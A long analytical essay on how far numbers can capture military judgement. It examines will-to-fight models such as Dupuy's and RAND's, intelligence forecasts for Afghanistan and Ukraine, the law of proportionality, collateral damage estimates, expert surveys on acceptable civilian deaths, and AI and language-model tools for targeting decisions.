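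$$\text{CEV} = \frac{R_1 / R_2}{P_1 / P_2}$$

If one side has two thirds of its enemy's combat power but achieves equal results, its combat effectiveness value is 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5.

Critics charged Dupuy with fitting his factors after the event, and the formula makes it easy to see why. Multiplying that side's combat power by 1.5 and rerunning the battle will give the right result, because the 1.5 was calculated from that result. The factor would also have come out at 1.5 if the troops had been ordinary and Dupuy had scored their guns too low, or if the enemy's headcount had been wrong. Any mistake in calculating combat power ends up in the factor that is supposed to represent the soldiers. Dupuy set his values for surprise in a similar way, by judging the difference between actual results and his model's. According to The Dupuy Institute, he never checked those values against his data.

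Dupuy's reasonable reply was that if the gap were only error, it should vary randomly from battle to battle, whereas German units in the Second World War repeatedly came out roughly 20 per cent ahead of American and British ones. But a bias in the choice of battles would also produce a consistent gap. The historian John Sloan Brown argued in 1986 that Dupuy had compared some of the better German divisions with more ordinary American ones.

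Fixing the values on some battles and then predicting others would settle such a dispute. Christopher Lawrence, later the institute's president, partly did this in the 1990s. He tested a later version of the model on 75 battalion-sized engagements, only three of which came from Dupuy's earlier database, according to The Dupuy Institute. Before running the model, Lawrence noticed two very different patterns of casualties in the data, which he discussed under the heading of "fanaticism". In his revised results, the number of engagements with badly wrong predictions fell from ten to five for the defender's casualties and from eight to seven for the attacker's. This is encouraging, but the same battles cannot be used both to suggest a correction to a model and to confirm it.

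### RAND's lists of factors

In 2018 RAND, an American research organisation, published two models of will to fight that it had built for the US Army. RAND acknowledged that neither produces a single number. The model for military units lists 29 factors and 61 subfactors, ranging from a soldier's desire for revenge to corruption in the state he serves. An analyst assessing a unit for a particular battle can add nine more, such as terrain, fatigue and the enemy's reputation. Connable, who led the work on units, suggests rating each factor from 1 to 20 and writing down the evidence beside it. He prefers scales with an even number of points because they have no middle point for analysts to settle on.

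Connable calls this a "ratio scale", although nobody has shown that a score of 10 means twice as much leadership as a score of 5. That would matter if analysts added up the ratings, but he intends them for a chart that shows the strongest and weakest factors and accompanies a written report. If the officer rates the garrison's food supply at 17 and its leadership at 3, her commander learns where to apply pressure, but not whether the garrison will break.

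The other model concerns governments, and asks why some carry on with a war and others stop. RAND (2018) started with a long list of possible variables, cut it to 42 after reading the literature and talking to experts, and then to the 15 that seemed most useful to the Army:

| | Political | Economic | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that shape a government's decision | Stakes, cohesion, civil-military relations, popular support, allies | Leverage over other countries | Capabilities |
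| Background conditions | Type of government, national identity | Resilience | Length of the conflict |
| Means of strengthening or weakening will | Diplomatic and defence engagement, indoctrination and messaging | Economic pressure | Casualties |

The researchers applied the model to 15 historical cases, most of them from the two World Wars and later wars between states. RAND's appendixes describe the procedure. For each case, the team read the available histories and answered 87 questions about national, operational and tactical will. They did this for the start, middle and end of the war, then marked the important variables with a plus, a minus or both to show whether they had strengthened or weakened the will to fight. Will was consistently greater where the public backed the war. Economic leverage and military capabilities were the variables that came up least often.

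These results can't show that the model would have worked in advance. The team knew how every war had ended, and deliberately chose some cases of strong will and some of weak. An analyst who knows that a government fought to the end will easily find signs of public support in its history. Different analysts might also have read the same histories differently, so RAND calls the coding "illustrative rather than authoritative". Several variables can also point either way, so analysts can use them to explain any war after it is over. For example, inflicting casualties may wear an enemy down or convince him that he is fighting for survival, and *National Will to Fight* acknowledges that the second is more likely in some scenarios.

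RAND also needed signs of will that didn't depend on the outcome. Its researchers noticed that otherwise one ends up saying that a country had a strong will to fight until it stopped fighting. They chose three signs, each judged relative to the enemy: a government's readiness to make sacrifices, to change its strategy as events change, and to take risks. These avoid the circular reasoning, but they can reflect things other than will. A competent government changes a failing strategy whether or not it is determined to win, and a desperate one may take risks because it is close to giving up.

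### Soldiers who never run away

Most military simulations omit the will to fight. A commentary in War on the Rocks complained that tables comparing equipment determine official predictions of how wars will end. One American soldier complained that the infantry in OneSAF, an Army simulation, "shed only tears of joy" and needed no sleep.

The RAND team used a model of fear in combat that the psychologist Steven Silver had developed in the 1990s for the commercial computer game *Close Combat*. Each soldier starts with traits such as aggressiveness, intelligence and humour. Being shot at or seeing friends hit changes his state of mind, and he may hesitate or run. The team put a simplified version into an Army infantry simulation called IWARS and ran the same battles with and without it. Hodges, Connable and colleagues (2019), in *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model*,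 report that the results changed in every comparison across 7,840 runs. In one series of face-to-face battles, at least one soldier in ten fled. Results moved by at least 10 per cent, often by 20 or 30, and in a few cases by about 60.

In *Will to Fight*, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) conclude that war games and simulations should include the factor. Hodges and colleagues go further and describe simulations without it as "skewed" by those percentages. But the percentages compare one simulation with another, not with a battle. The breaking points in the Lanchester example also changed the outcome, and they were invented for that example. Swapping them, so that the smaller side broke at 10 per cent and the larger at 30, changed the outcome in the opposite direction. A large effect in a simulation shows that an error in the factor could greatly distort the results, but it is not evidence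 that the value in the software is close to the real one, or even that using it is better than leaving the factor out.

Hodges and colleagues know this. They describe a figure such as 14.2 for one soldier's will to fight as a stand-in for analysis, and admit that there is little data on how people perform in combat alongside measurements of the factors thought to affect them. Their newer version for OneSAF illustrates how many such figures a simulation needs. A soldier who hesitates waits five seconds before firing again. His willingness to fight also depends on his comrades, by a formula from research on how opinions spread in small groups:

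$$y_i(t+1) = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j(t) + (1 - a_i)\, y_i(1)$$

Here *y* is a soldier's willingness to fight on a scale from 0 to 1, *w* is how much each comrade influences him, and *a* is how far he is swayed by the group rather than by his own starting attitude. If he began at 0.8, his comrades now average 0.4, and *a* is 0.5, he drops to 0.6. If *a* is 0.2, he drops only to 0.72. The equation is a sensible way to express how fear spreads, but using it requires someone to estimate *a* and every *w* for each soldier, and the army may not let researchers in to collect the data.

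The team planned to adjust the numbers until the simulation matched real benchmarks. This is standard practice, but it has the same problem as Dupuy's values unless some benchmarks are kept back for testing. *War Games* (Fletcher, Apkarian and colleagues, 2011) has the same weakness. It turned a theory of battle by the sociologist Randall Collins into a set of linked equations. In the simulation, advantages in morale led to quick victories, and advantages in material led to longer wars that often ended by attrition. A version for the American Civil War seemed to agree with history, but the researchers already knew the outcome.

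### Kabul and Kyiv

Two recent wars tested official predictions of will to fight. On 8 July 2021 President Biden said that 300,000 Afghan troops, as well equipped as any army in the world, faced about 75,000 Taliban, and that a Taliban takeover of the whole country was highly unlikely. Intelligence estimates were gloomier. According to press reports, one in June was that the government would last perhaps six months after the Americans left, and by the second week of August the estimate for Kabul was about 90 days. The Taliban captured the first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on the 15th.

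By the square law, the Taliban would have needed fighters sixteen times as effective as the government's to overcome odds of four to one. The government's 300,000 included police and, as at Mosul, men who existed only on the payroll, which partly explains the Taliban's victory. But many real units also surrendered or went home almost without fighting.

In 2017, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that the tools for assessing Afghan forces concentrated on staffing, equipment and training, and so masked corruption and the will to fight. After the collapse, his office concluded that the most important short-term cause was the American decision to withdraw, first agreed with the Taliban at Doha in 2020. It found that the decision had destroyed the morale of soldiers who relied on American air support and contractors, and who now expected their own side to lose. In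 RAND's table, this would have appeared as a large minus under "allies". Using the table might have led someone to record that minus, but the table offers no way to work out whether it outweighed everything on the other side.

It would not have given a date either. The Taliban made deals with local commanders, many of whom were watching to see what the others did. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how small differences between individuals can change the outcome in this kind of situation. If there are ten garrisons along a road, and the first commander will surrender in any case, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, all ten surrender. If the second commander instead waits for two others, only one garrison surrenders, although the average commander is almost exactly as willing to fight as before. An analyst with an excellent measure of average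 morale could not tell these two cases apart. That may be why even the pessimists about Afghanistan expected the collapse to take months.

American officials made the opposite error about Ukraine, underestimating its will to fight. American agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade, but in early February 2022 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Ukrainians held the city, and by early April Russian forces had withdrawn from around it. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment on his part.

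In May he added that the intelligence agencies had never formally assessed that the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. Senator Angus King replied that they had never assessed that the Ukrainians had it, either. The missing assessment was probably part of what went wrong. A forecast that a capital will fall in three days has to assume something about how hard its defenders will fight, and people can challenge that assumption only if someone writes it down. The agencies began a review of how they judge the will to fight of foreign governments and armies.

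The forecasts were wrong partly because they underrated Ukrainian morale, but also because they overrated Russian planning and supply. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said that will and capacity were both hard to analyse. Some evidence about will came from a December 2021 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, in which about a third of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion with arms. But nobody knew whether a third was a lot, because few countries had asked this question shortly before being invaded.

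Milley drew a different lesson from Afghanistan, telling the Senate in September 2021 that once American advisers had left the Afghan units, the United States could still count trucks and guns but could no longer judge leadership and will. Advisers do see things that satellites don't, but South Vietnam had plenty of them, and Connable describes how badly they and their generals misjudged the South Vietnamese 18th Division. The senior American commander called its performance "miserable" in 1968, and his deputy thought it second rate two years later. In 1975, as the country collapsed, the division held off a force three times its size at Xuan Loc. The generals' judgements may have been fair at the time, but a unit that fights poorly in one situation may fight ferociously in another, so any rating of the unit is of limited use in predicting how it will fight its next battle.

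People sometimes judge the will to fight well. From 1954 to 1974, CIA analysts repeatedly and correctly reported that North Vietnam's leaders intended to fight on, but American policymakers preferred their own impressions. Connable thinks a structured method might have made the analysts more persuasive. That may be true, but the policymakers had strong reasons not to want to hear the analysts' conclusion.

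### Letters, intercepts and surrenders

Soldiers' words and actions may reveal more about an army's morale than an outsider's rating. In the Second World War, British censors read soldiers' letters home and compiled regular reports on morale from them. Software can now analyse letters, intercepted calls and social media on a far larger scale, but more material will not help if it is unrepresentative. Soldiers who know that someone is listening are careful about what they say. Ukraine also selected which intercepted calls from miserable Russian soldiers to publish in 2022, so what a program learned from them would partly reflect Ukraine's publicity aims as well as Russian morale.

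German intelligence made a similar mistake in 1916. Before the attack on Verdun, it mistook the rotation of French troops out of the line for desertion. It also gave too much weight to the low spirits of French prisoners, although newly captured soldiers are usually dispirited. The Germans expected the French to collapse quickly, but the battle lasted ten months and, by Connable's figures, killed more than 300,000 Germans.

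Surrenders and desertions can be counted, but they depend on opportunity as well as morale. The Ukrainian defenders of the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol surrendered in May 2022 after a siege of nearly three months. A model that treated every surrender as a sign of low morale would class them with a garrison that surrendered on the first day. It would also overlook demoralised troops who have nobody nearby to surrender to.

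A fair test of such a system would have it forecast each week which units will give way the following week, using armies, or at least units, that were not in its training data. The forecasts would have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that any unit that is surrounded and short of ammunition will give way. Otherwise the software may only have learned to detect encirclement from complaints about it. Testers would also have to agree on what counts as giving way. Connable and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the American forces adopt a single definition of will to fight, but there was still no official joint definition in early 2026.

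Even a system that passed would raise many false alarms, because few units collapse in any given week. Suppose 5 units in 100 are about to break, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. On average, it will flag 4 units that are about to break and 9.5 that aren't, so about seven alarms in ten will be wrong. The brigade could still use an alarm about the garrison as a reason to send out a patrol or question another deserter, but the alarm by itself would be a poor reason to attack at dawn.

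## Proportionality: weighing military advantage against civilian harm

Suppose the brigade concludes that the garrison will hold out as long as its commander can give orders, and that bombing his command post might end the siege. The command post is in the basement of a block of flats. Even if the staff has judged the garrison's morale well, it still has to decide how many civilian deaths the chance of ending the siege would justify.

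### The rule and the reasonable commander

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but both accept a rule of proportionality as binding. The rule covers attacks on military targets, because deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the advantage.

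An attacker has a separate duty to take all feasible precautions. The brigade might warn the residents, wait until most have left, or choose a smaller bomb. If a smaller bomb would destroy the command post just as well, the brigade has to use it, even if the harm from the larger one would not have been excessive. Proportionality applies to the harm that remains after these precautions.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the rule applies to the decision, not its result. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same position. Broude and Levy (2019) point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators may consider only the information available when the commander decided. If the brigade had good reason to think the flats were empty but thirty people were sheltering there, their deaths do not in themselves make the attack unlawful, though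 a failure to check might. A commander who sincerely thinks enemy civilians hardly matter would still fail the standard, because it is not purely subjective. But it doesn't supply a number, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the Protocol, refers commanders to "common sense and good faith".

To apply the rule, the staff has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm is excessive relative to the advantage. Numbers help a great deal with estimating the harm, somewhat with estimating the advantage, and much less with the final decision.

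### Estimating the harm

Armed forces estimate the harm by a procedure called *collateral damage estimation*. Planners choose a weapon, work out how far its blast and fragments would reach, list the buildings within that area, and estimate how many people will be in each one at the planned time. In simplified form, if building *i* normally holds *N* people, a share *s* of them is present, and the strike would kill a fraction *k* of those present, the expected number of deaths is

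$$H = \sum_i N_i\, s_i\, k_i$$

Suppose the block of flats normally houses 10 people and the house next door 20, and half the town has fled. The strike would kill 80 per cent of the people in the flats and 10 per cent of those next door. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 in the flats and 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 next door, or 5 in all.

Engineers can test how far a blast reaches, but estimates of how many people are within that range are often little more than guesses. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, the Israeli army has compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a neighbourhood with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate, so a building that had housed ten people in a half-empty neighbourhood was counted as holding five. They typically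 did not watch the building to see who was there.

Families tend to leave together or stay together, so such a building may well hold ten people or none, but will seldom hold five. In the brigade's example, the estimate is five deaths, but the strike would be about equally likely to kill one person or nine. Such estimates could be accurate on average over hundreds of strikes and still be wrong about nearly every one. If relatives from elsewhere have moved in, even the average will be too low. The total also leaves out people who die later because the strike cut off their water or wrecked a clinic. It is only a proxy for the harm that the law covers, which includes injuries and property damage.

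American forces used these estimates together with *non-combatant casualty cut-off values*. A cut-off value was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. It was sometimes zero, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was reportedly 30. The cut-off did not determine whether a strike was lawful. A strike expected to kill five civilians to destroy one parked truck could be unlawful even if it fell below the cut-off, and a strike above the cut-off could be lawful. A busy staff could easily come to treat anything below the cut-off as permitted. The Pentagon had removed these values from its doctrine by 2018.

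How a report describes the people at risk may matter, as well as how many there are. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments with 2,204 participants about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few participants endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Even if the count is correct, a screen that lists "three unidentified persons" could therefore lead its users to give those people less weight than the law requires.

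### Estimating the advantage

Lawyers do not fully agree on what counts as a military advantage. One contributor to Just Security, replying to the legal scholars Cohen and Shany, argues that it includes stopping attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians, but not merely sparing the population the fear that lawful attacks cause.

Even when people agree that something counts as a military advantage, its size depends on a forecast about a single event. The Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer proposes expressing the advantage as lives saved, on both sides, wherever possible, in a response included in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). Suppose that storming the town would kill 100 soldiers, and that destroying the command post would raise the chance of a surrender without an assault from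 40 to 60 per cent. The strike would then save 20 lives on average. If it raised the chance only to 45 per cent, it would save 5, the same as the number of civilians it is expected to kill. Few staffs could say with confidence whether 45 or 60 per cent was closer to the truth.

Kremnitzer warns that people tend to exaggerate the advantage of an attack they want to make. He suggests they ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy carried out a similar attack for a similar gain. This won't produce a precise number, but it may show them that they have overestimated the advantage.

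### Whether lives and advantage share a unit

Many writers hold that proportionality is beyond calculation because its two sides are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no common unit in which they can be weighed. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To find that civilian harm is excessive, one has to compare it with the military advantage.
2. A calculation can compare two things only if they share a unit.
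3. Civilian harm and military advantage share no unit.
4. Therefore no calculation can establish that the harm is excessive.

Kremnitzer's proposal does little to weaken the premise that military advantage and civilian harm share no unit. Even with lives on both sides, the staff still has to decide whether a soldier's life counts for as much as a civilian's, and whether the enemy's soldiers count for as much as its own. There is also reason to doubt that an exact rate of exchange exists. Suppose a commander can't say whether advancing a week sooner is worth three civilian deaths. If the two were exactly balanced, gaining one more hour ought to settle the matter, and it plainly wouldn't. The commander may just not know the true rate, but nobody has suggested how he could find it.

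The premise about calculation is too strong. Killing 200 civilians to destroy one truck is excessive, and nobody needs an exact rate to see this. A staff could program rough limits into a tool and have it flag every strike that falls outside those limits. The argument therefore works only for cases where reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm is excessive. The conclusion also doesn't show that a person should make the decision, because if no common unit exists, the commander doesn't have one either.

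Defenders of numbers reply that every decision implies a rate of exchange, whether or not anyone writes it down. Let *λ* be the number of soldiers' lives that a strike must save to justify one civilian death. A commander who decides on three strikes reveals something about his *λ* each time:

| Strike | Expected civilian deaths | Soldiers' lives saved | Decision | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
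| Command post | 5 | 20 | Approved | *λ* is at most 4 |
| Ammunition store | 10 | 20 | Refused | *λ* is more than 2 |
| Mortar position | 8 | 12 | Approved | *λ* is at most 1.5 |

No single value of *λ* fits all three decisions. There may be a good explanation, for instance that the intelligence about the ammunition store was poor, or that he refused that strike for political reasons although it would have been lawful. He may also have approved the strike on the mortar position in anger after losing men to it. Unless somebody writes the figures down, nobody is likely to notice the inconsistency and ask about it.

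Critics reply that past decisions can imply a rate without justifying it. A commander who approved every strike put to him would also have an implied rate, and could be consistent. Averaging the decisions of a hundred commanders would show what they had been willing to do, but not whether they should have done it. An official rate might also encourage strikes, if staffs came to treat the permitted deaths as an allowance to use up. Working out the implied rate afterwards is a good way to find inconsistent decisions, but it would be a mistake to approve a new strike just because it matches that rate.

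### The quantification fallacy

Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision tools may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning it requires. In 2026 she extended the argument and named the underlying error the "quantification fallacy", the belief that the moral and legal difficulties of war can be reduced to measurable inputs and outputs for a computer to process quickly.

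She begins with the law, which requires a reasonable commander to weigh the circumstances of each attack in good faith when judging whether harm is excessive. She counts mental injury, displacement and lost livelihoods as harm, as well as deaths. She then traces a history from the hamlet grades in Vietnam, through collateral damage estimates and drone strikes on people whose behaviour fitted a suspicious pattern, to the casualty cut-off values. She argues that AI tools extend this existing way of thinking at a speed and scale that leave people less time to question it.

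The next part of the argument is psychological. Commanders may accept a tool's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and the first number they see may pull their own estimate towards it (anchoring). They may leave more and more of the reasoning to the software and lose the skill through lack of practice. A tool may also show them a few options without revealing what it has left out. Because targeting is a repeated cycle, the harm they accept in one round can become the starting point for what they accept in the next.

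Dorsey thinks these habits also distort the law. A staff that begins with a number of permitted deaths may ask whether 20 are acceptable before asking whether it could avoid them. She would keep the tools but build in fixed points for legal deliberation, train commanders by comparing past cases, and use civilians' own accounts of the harm. She would also have armed forces compare the harm they expected with the harm that occurred, using the same measures for both.

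Her point about precautions is persuasive, and it would hold even if every estimate were accurate. Her proposal to compare expected with actual harm is also sensible, but it requires a good deal of quantification. This is consistent with her argument if the fallacy is treating a number as proof that the harm is acceptable, since people can count a building's occupants more carefully without doing that. But she often treats careful counting and the fallacy as parts of one trend, and a reader could conclude that better casualty estimates are part of the problem.

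Other parts of Dorsey's case need more evidence. She argues that algorithmic systems will always be too inflexible to handle the qualitative side of military decisions. She bases this mainly on how such systems work and on studies in which language models missed subtle meanings, rather than on trials comparing current systems with commanders. Her evidence that people lose their skills includes a study of doctors who became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI. The worry that commanders would also lose skill is reasonable, but nobody has compared the civilian harm from similar operations with and without these tools. She also assumes that commanders assess proportionality reasonably well without them.

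### Asking the experts for a number

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. Its subjects were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

All participants read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. In one scenario, its army could strike the enemy's general headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it could strike a fairly small air base, one of the enemy's three. Both targets were close to densely populated areas, and the army could not gain the same advantage with less harm. Participants who considered the target legitimate then said how many civilian deaths would be permissible. They could answer none, almost any number, or a particular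 number, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

The academics and officers seemed to understand the rule in principle. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, whereas the public divided fairly evenly between "none", "almost any number" and a particular figure. But the experts who named a figure did not agree on it. The 2019 report by Statman and colleagues gives these results:

| | Academics | Officers | Public |
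|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median limit | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base: median limit | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |
| People who named a figure (headquarters, air base) | 66, 69 | 99, 99 | 196, 160 |

So a quarter of these officers would have stopped at 30 deaths or fewer for the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. A few very large answers raised the academics' average for the headquarters to 2,027, although their median was 125. Statman and colleagues had proposed a practical test of agreement, in which the middle half of the answers should span a range no larger than the median. When they divided the experts by nationality, no group passed. The ratio of that range to the median was lowest, at 1.15, for academics from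 outside the United States judging the headquarters, and highest, at 5.43, for American officers judging the same target.

On average, academics and officers permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should, but the public did not reliably do so. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that legal experts responded to the considerations that ought to matter. However, the officers' median was 50 deaths for both targets, so the difference in their average must have come from only some of them.

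Professional background made little difference. Lawyers answered much as philosophers did, and officers with combat experience answered much as those without it. Nationality mattered a good deal more. American academics and officers set higher limits on acceptable civilian deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the finding that most interested the researchers was that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

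The experiment also varied three details that should not affect the answer: the order of the scenarios, whether the attack lay in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned that about 30 civilians would die. Statman and colleagues conclude that academics and the public were open to bias, and report no evidence of it among officers. The support for this is weak, because only two of the nine tests (three details in each of three groups) reached even the lenient 10 per cent level of significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The figure of 30 seemed to lower the limits set by academics and the public, though this may have been chance, and it had no visible effect on officers. These results give little support to Dorsey's fear of anchoring, but the groups were too small to dismiss it. An anchor can also work in civilians' favour if it is lower than the number of deaths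 a commander would otherwise have accepted.

The disagreement over the limits is much harder to explain away, but not all of it was necessarily about values. Fewer than a quarter of the academics named a figure for the headquarters, and those who did may not have been typical. The scenario described the headquarters' strategic value as considerable but did not specify how its loss would affect the war. One officer might have imagined an early surrender and another a reserve headquarters taking over within the hour, so they could have given very different limits even if they weighed lives in the same way. Kremnitzer makes this point in his response, and adds that the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions also contributed. A follow-up study could separate these causes by stating the advantage, for instance as 200 lives saved, and measuring how much disagreement remained.

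Sulitzeanu-Kenan says proportionality lacks a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. He and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find it. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the Israel Democracy Institute.

### Human judgement as a safeguard

These results complicate the case for relying on human judgement to protect civilians from algorithms. Human judgement seems to offer some protection against the worst attacks, because experts largely agree that a strike is unlawful when the harm is enormous and the gain small. But it doesn't set a predictable limit on civilian harm. Whether the people in the flats live or die could depend on which officer is on duty, even if every officer is sincerely trying to follow the law.

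A panel would reduce the role of luck. If a third of officers would approve a strike and the rest would refuse it, two officers picked at random would disagree about 44 per cent of the time. Two panels of nine, each deciding by majority vote, would disagree about 25 per cent of the time. But if the officers all come from an army with permissive habits, the panel will just be more consistently permissive. Software can also be reliable, in that it gives the same answer to the same case every time. But because there is no independent standard of "excessive", nobody can test whether its answers are valid, just as nobody could test the validity of the hamlet grades.

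It isn't obvious that military experts should set the standard. A contributor to Just Security argues that weighing lives against military gain is a moral judgement rather than a technical military one, and notes that in some armed forces civilian political leaders make it in certain contexts. Officers know more than the public about what a headquarters does, which helps them estimate the military advantage of attacking one, but this doesn't necessarily make them better judges of what a life is worth.

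*In Bello Proportionality* (2022) argues that the wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. An army can try to select and train for good character, but two decent commanders may still set very different limits on civilian harm.

Amichai Cohen's response to the experiment is more practical. He thinks the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and that the rule protects civilians mainly by imposing duties of care. A commander has to gather as much information as one could reasonably expect, plan to reduce the harm, and warn civilians unless a warning would make the attack fail. As far as time allows, whoever knows most about how the attack would affect civilians should make the decision, and the army must investigate when civilians die. Cohen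 says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had not taken every precaution, and that no court has ever convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

Investigators can check whether a commander did these things, often from records, without first agreeing on how much a life is worth. Software could help by listing precautions the staff has overlooked. But a commander who had taken every precaution and still expected 300 deaths would have to decide whether to go ahead, and people who agree on all of Cohen's duties could disagree about that decision.

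### Models that assess proportionality

Some researchers are nonetheless building software to assess proportionality. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a model that combines a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with fuzzy logic, which treats terms such as "high" as matters of degree. The model estimates the collateral damage and the military advantage, then proposes a decision on proportionality. Maathuis and Scharringa report that it contributes to existing models in accuracy and explainability.

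Measuring such a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its outputs with. Investigations after real strikes could supply these for collateral damage, but the answers for "excessive" have to come from somebody's judgement. If a panel of experts labels the cases, accuracy means agreement with that panel. If the developers generate the labels from their own rule, accuracy means the network has recovered that rule.

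The answers that Statman and colleagues collected suggest that the choice of panel could matter a great deal. If a strike on the headquarters were expected to kill 80 civilians, most of the officers would call it excessive and at least half of the academics would allow it, judging by the limits the respondents gave. A network trained on the officers' verdicts could therefore reject a strike that a network trained on the academics' verdicts would approve, and each could score very well against its own panel. Training on American or Israeli officers' verdicts might also produce different networks.

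In *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Clara Maathuis instead simulates decision-makers and their environment. An *agent-based model* uses many software units, called agents, that each perceive their surroundings and act on them, to show what happens when they interact. Some agents follow simple if-then rules, while others have goals and plans. The inputs to Maathuis's model include the mission's objectives, the conditions and the available intelligence. She based the model on published research and expertise in the field, and refined it by simulating a range of scenarios.

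Simulations like this can help with the factual questions. Maathuis describes a US Air Force simulation from 2004 that ran two scenarios under different rules of engagement and showed the trade-off between completing the mission and harming civilians. A staff could learn that a stricter rule would spare ten civilians but delay the capture of a bridge by two hours, and they would still have to decide whether capturing it sooner justified those deaths. Maathuis also suggests that AI could reduce the subjectivity of proportionality judgements. It could reduce the variation between commanders, but the subjective choices would remain in the agents' rules, where a commander is less likely to see them.

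A third model in this line of research uses *Q-learning*, in which a program tries out actions in a simulation and learns from the rewards it receives. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, it updates its estimate *Q* of how good that action is:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new situation, *η* sets how fast the program learns, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Nobody has to supply the right answer for each case, which may look like a way round the problem of labels. But somebody has to write the reward. The simplest version for a strike would be

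$$r = A - \lambda H$$

where *A* is the advantage in soldiers' lives saved, *H* is the number of civilian deaths, and *λ* is the same rate of exchange as before. For the strike on the command post, which would save 20 soldiers and kill 5 civilians, the reward averages 20 − 5*λ*. If refusing a strike earns nothing, the program will learn to approve this one when *λ* is 3 and refuse it when *λ* is 5. A million simulated strikes would not tell it which value was right. A more elaborate reward might contain dozens of weights, and the rate of exchange would then be harder to find, but it would still be there.

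Developers could instead design tools that show the disagreement. For the strike with 80 expected deaths, a tool could report how many officers and academics would refuse it, which precautions might reduce the deaths, and how much the military advantage depends on a guess about the enemy's reserve headquarters. The commander would still have to decide, but would know that other experts, given the same facts, had reached different decisions.

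## Language models and qualitative evidence

The formal models described so far can use the intelligence officer's remark about a bluff only after somebody turns it into a number, a rule or a node in a network. A language model can read the remark as she wrote it, along with patrol reports, interviews with deserters and the army's doctrine. If a report mentions a quarrel over pay, the quarrel can affect the model's advice even if nobody decided in advance to treat such quarrels as a variable.

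The staff loses something in exchange. With a weighted score, anyone can look up how much surprise counts for. In a language model the weighting is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a list of priorities, and a remark that matters a great deal in one case file may not matter in the next. The staff can only estimate its influence from outside, by running the same file many times with the remark and without it:

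$$\Delta = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{file with remark}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{file without it})$$

Suppose the tool recommends an attack in 30 of 50 runs with the remark and in 20 of 50 without it. The remark seems to add 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way. With 500 runs for each condition, the margin would be about 6 points. Even then, the estimate would apply only to this file and this version of the model.

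### Interviewing by comparison

Experts who can't explain how they reached a judgement may still be able to say how cases differ. In the 1950s the American psychologist George Kelly developed the *repertory grid*, an interview method based on such comparisons. The interviewer picks three cases the expert knows well and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The expert answers with a contrast in their own words. The interviewer repeats this with other groups of three until no new contrasts come up, then asks the expert to rate every case on every contrast.

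The officer's grid for garrisons she has watched might look like this:

| Contrast, rated from 1 to 5 | Mill town | River port | Hill fort | Besieged town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes threats unprompted (1) or keeps quiet (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sends families away (1) or keeps them (5) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| What happened | Left | Left | Held | Not yet known |

The siege feels like a bluff to her because, on both contrasts in the grid, the town resembles the two garrisons that left. Three past cases are too few to establish whether this resemblance predicts anything.

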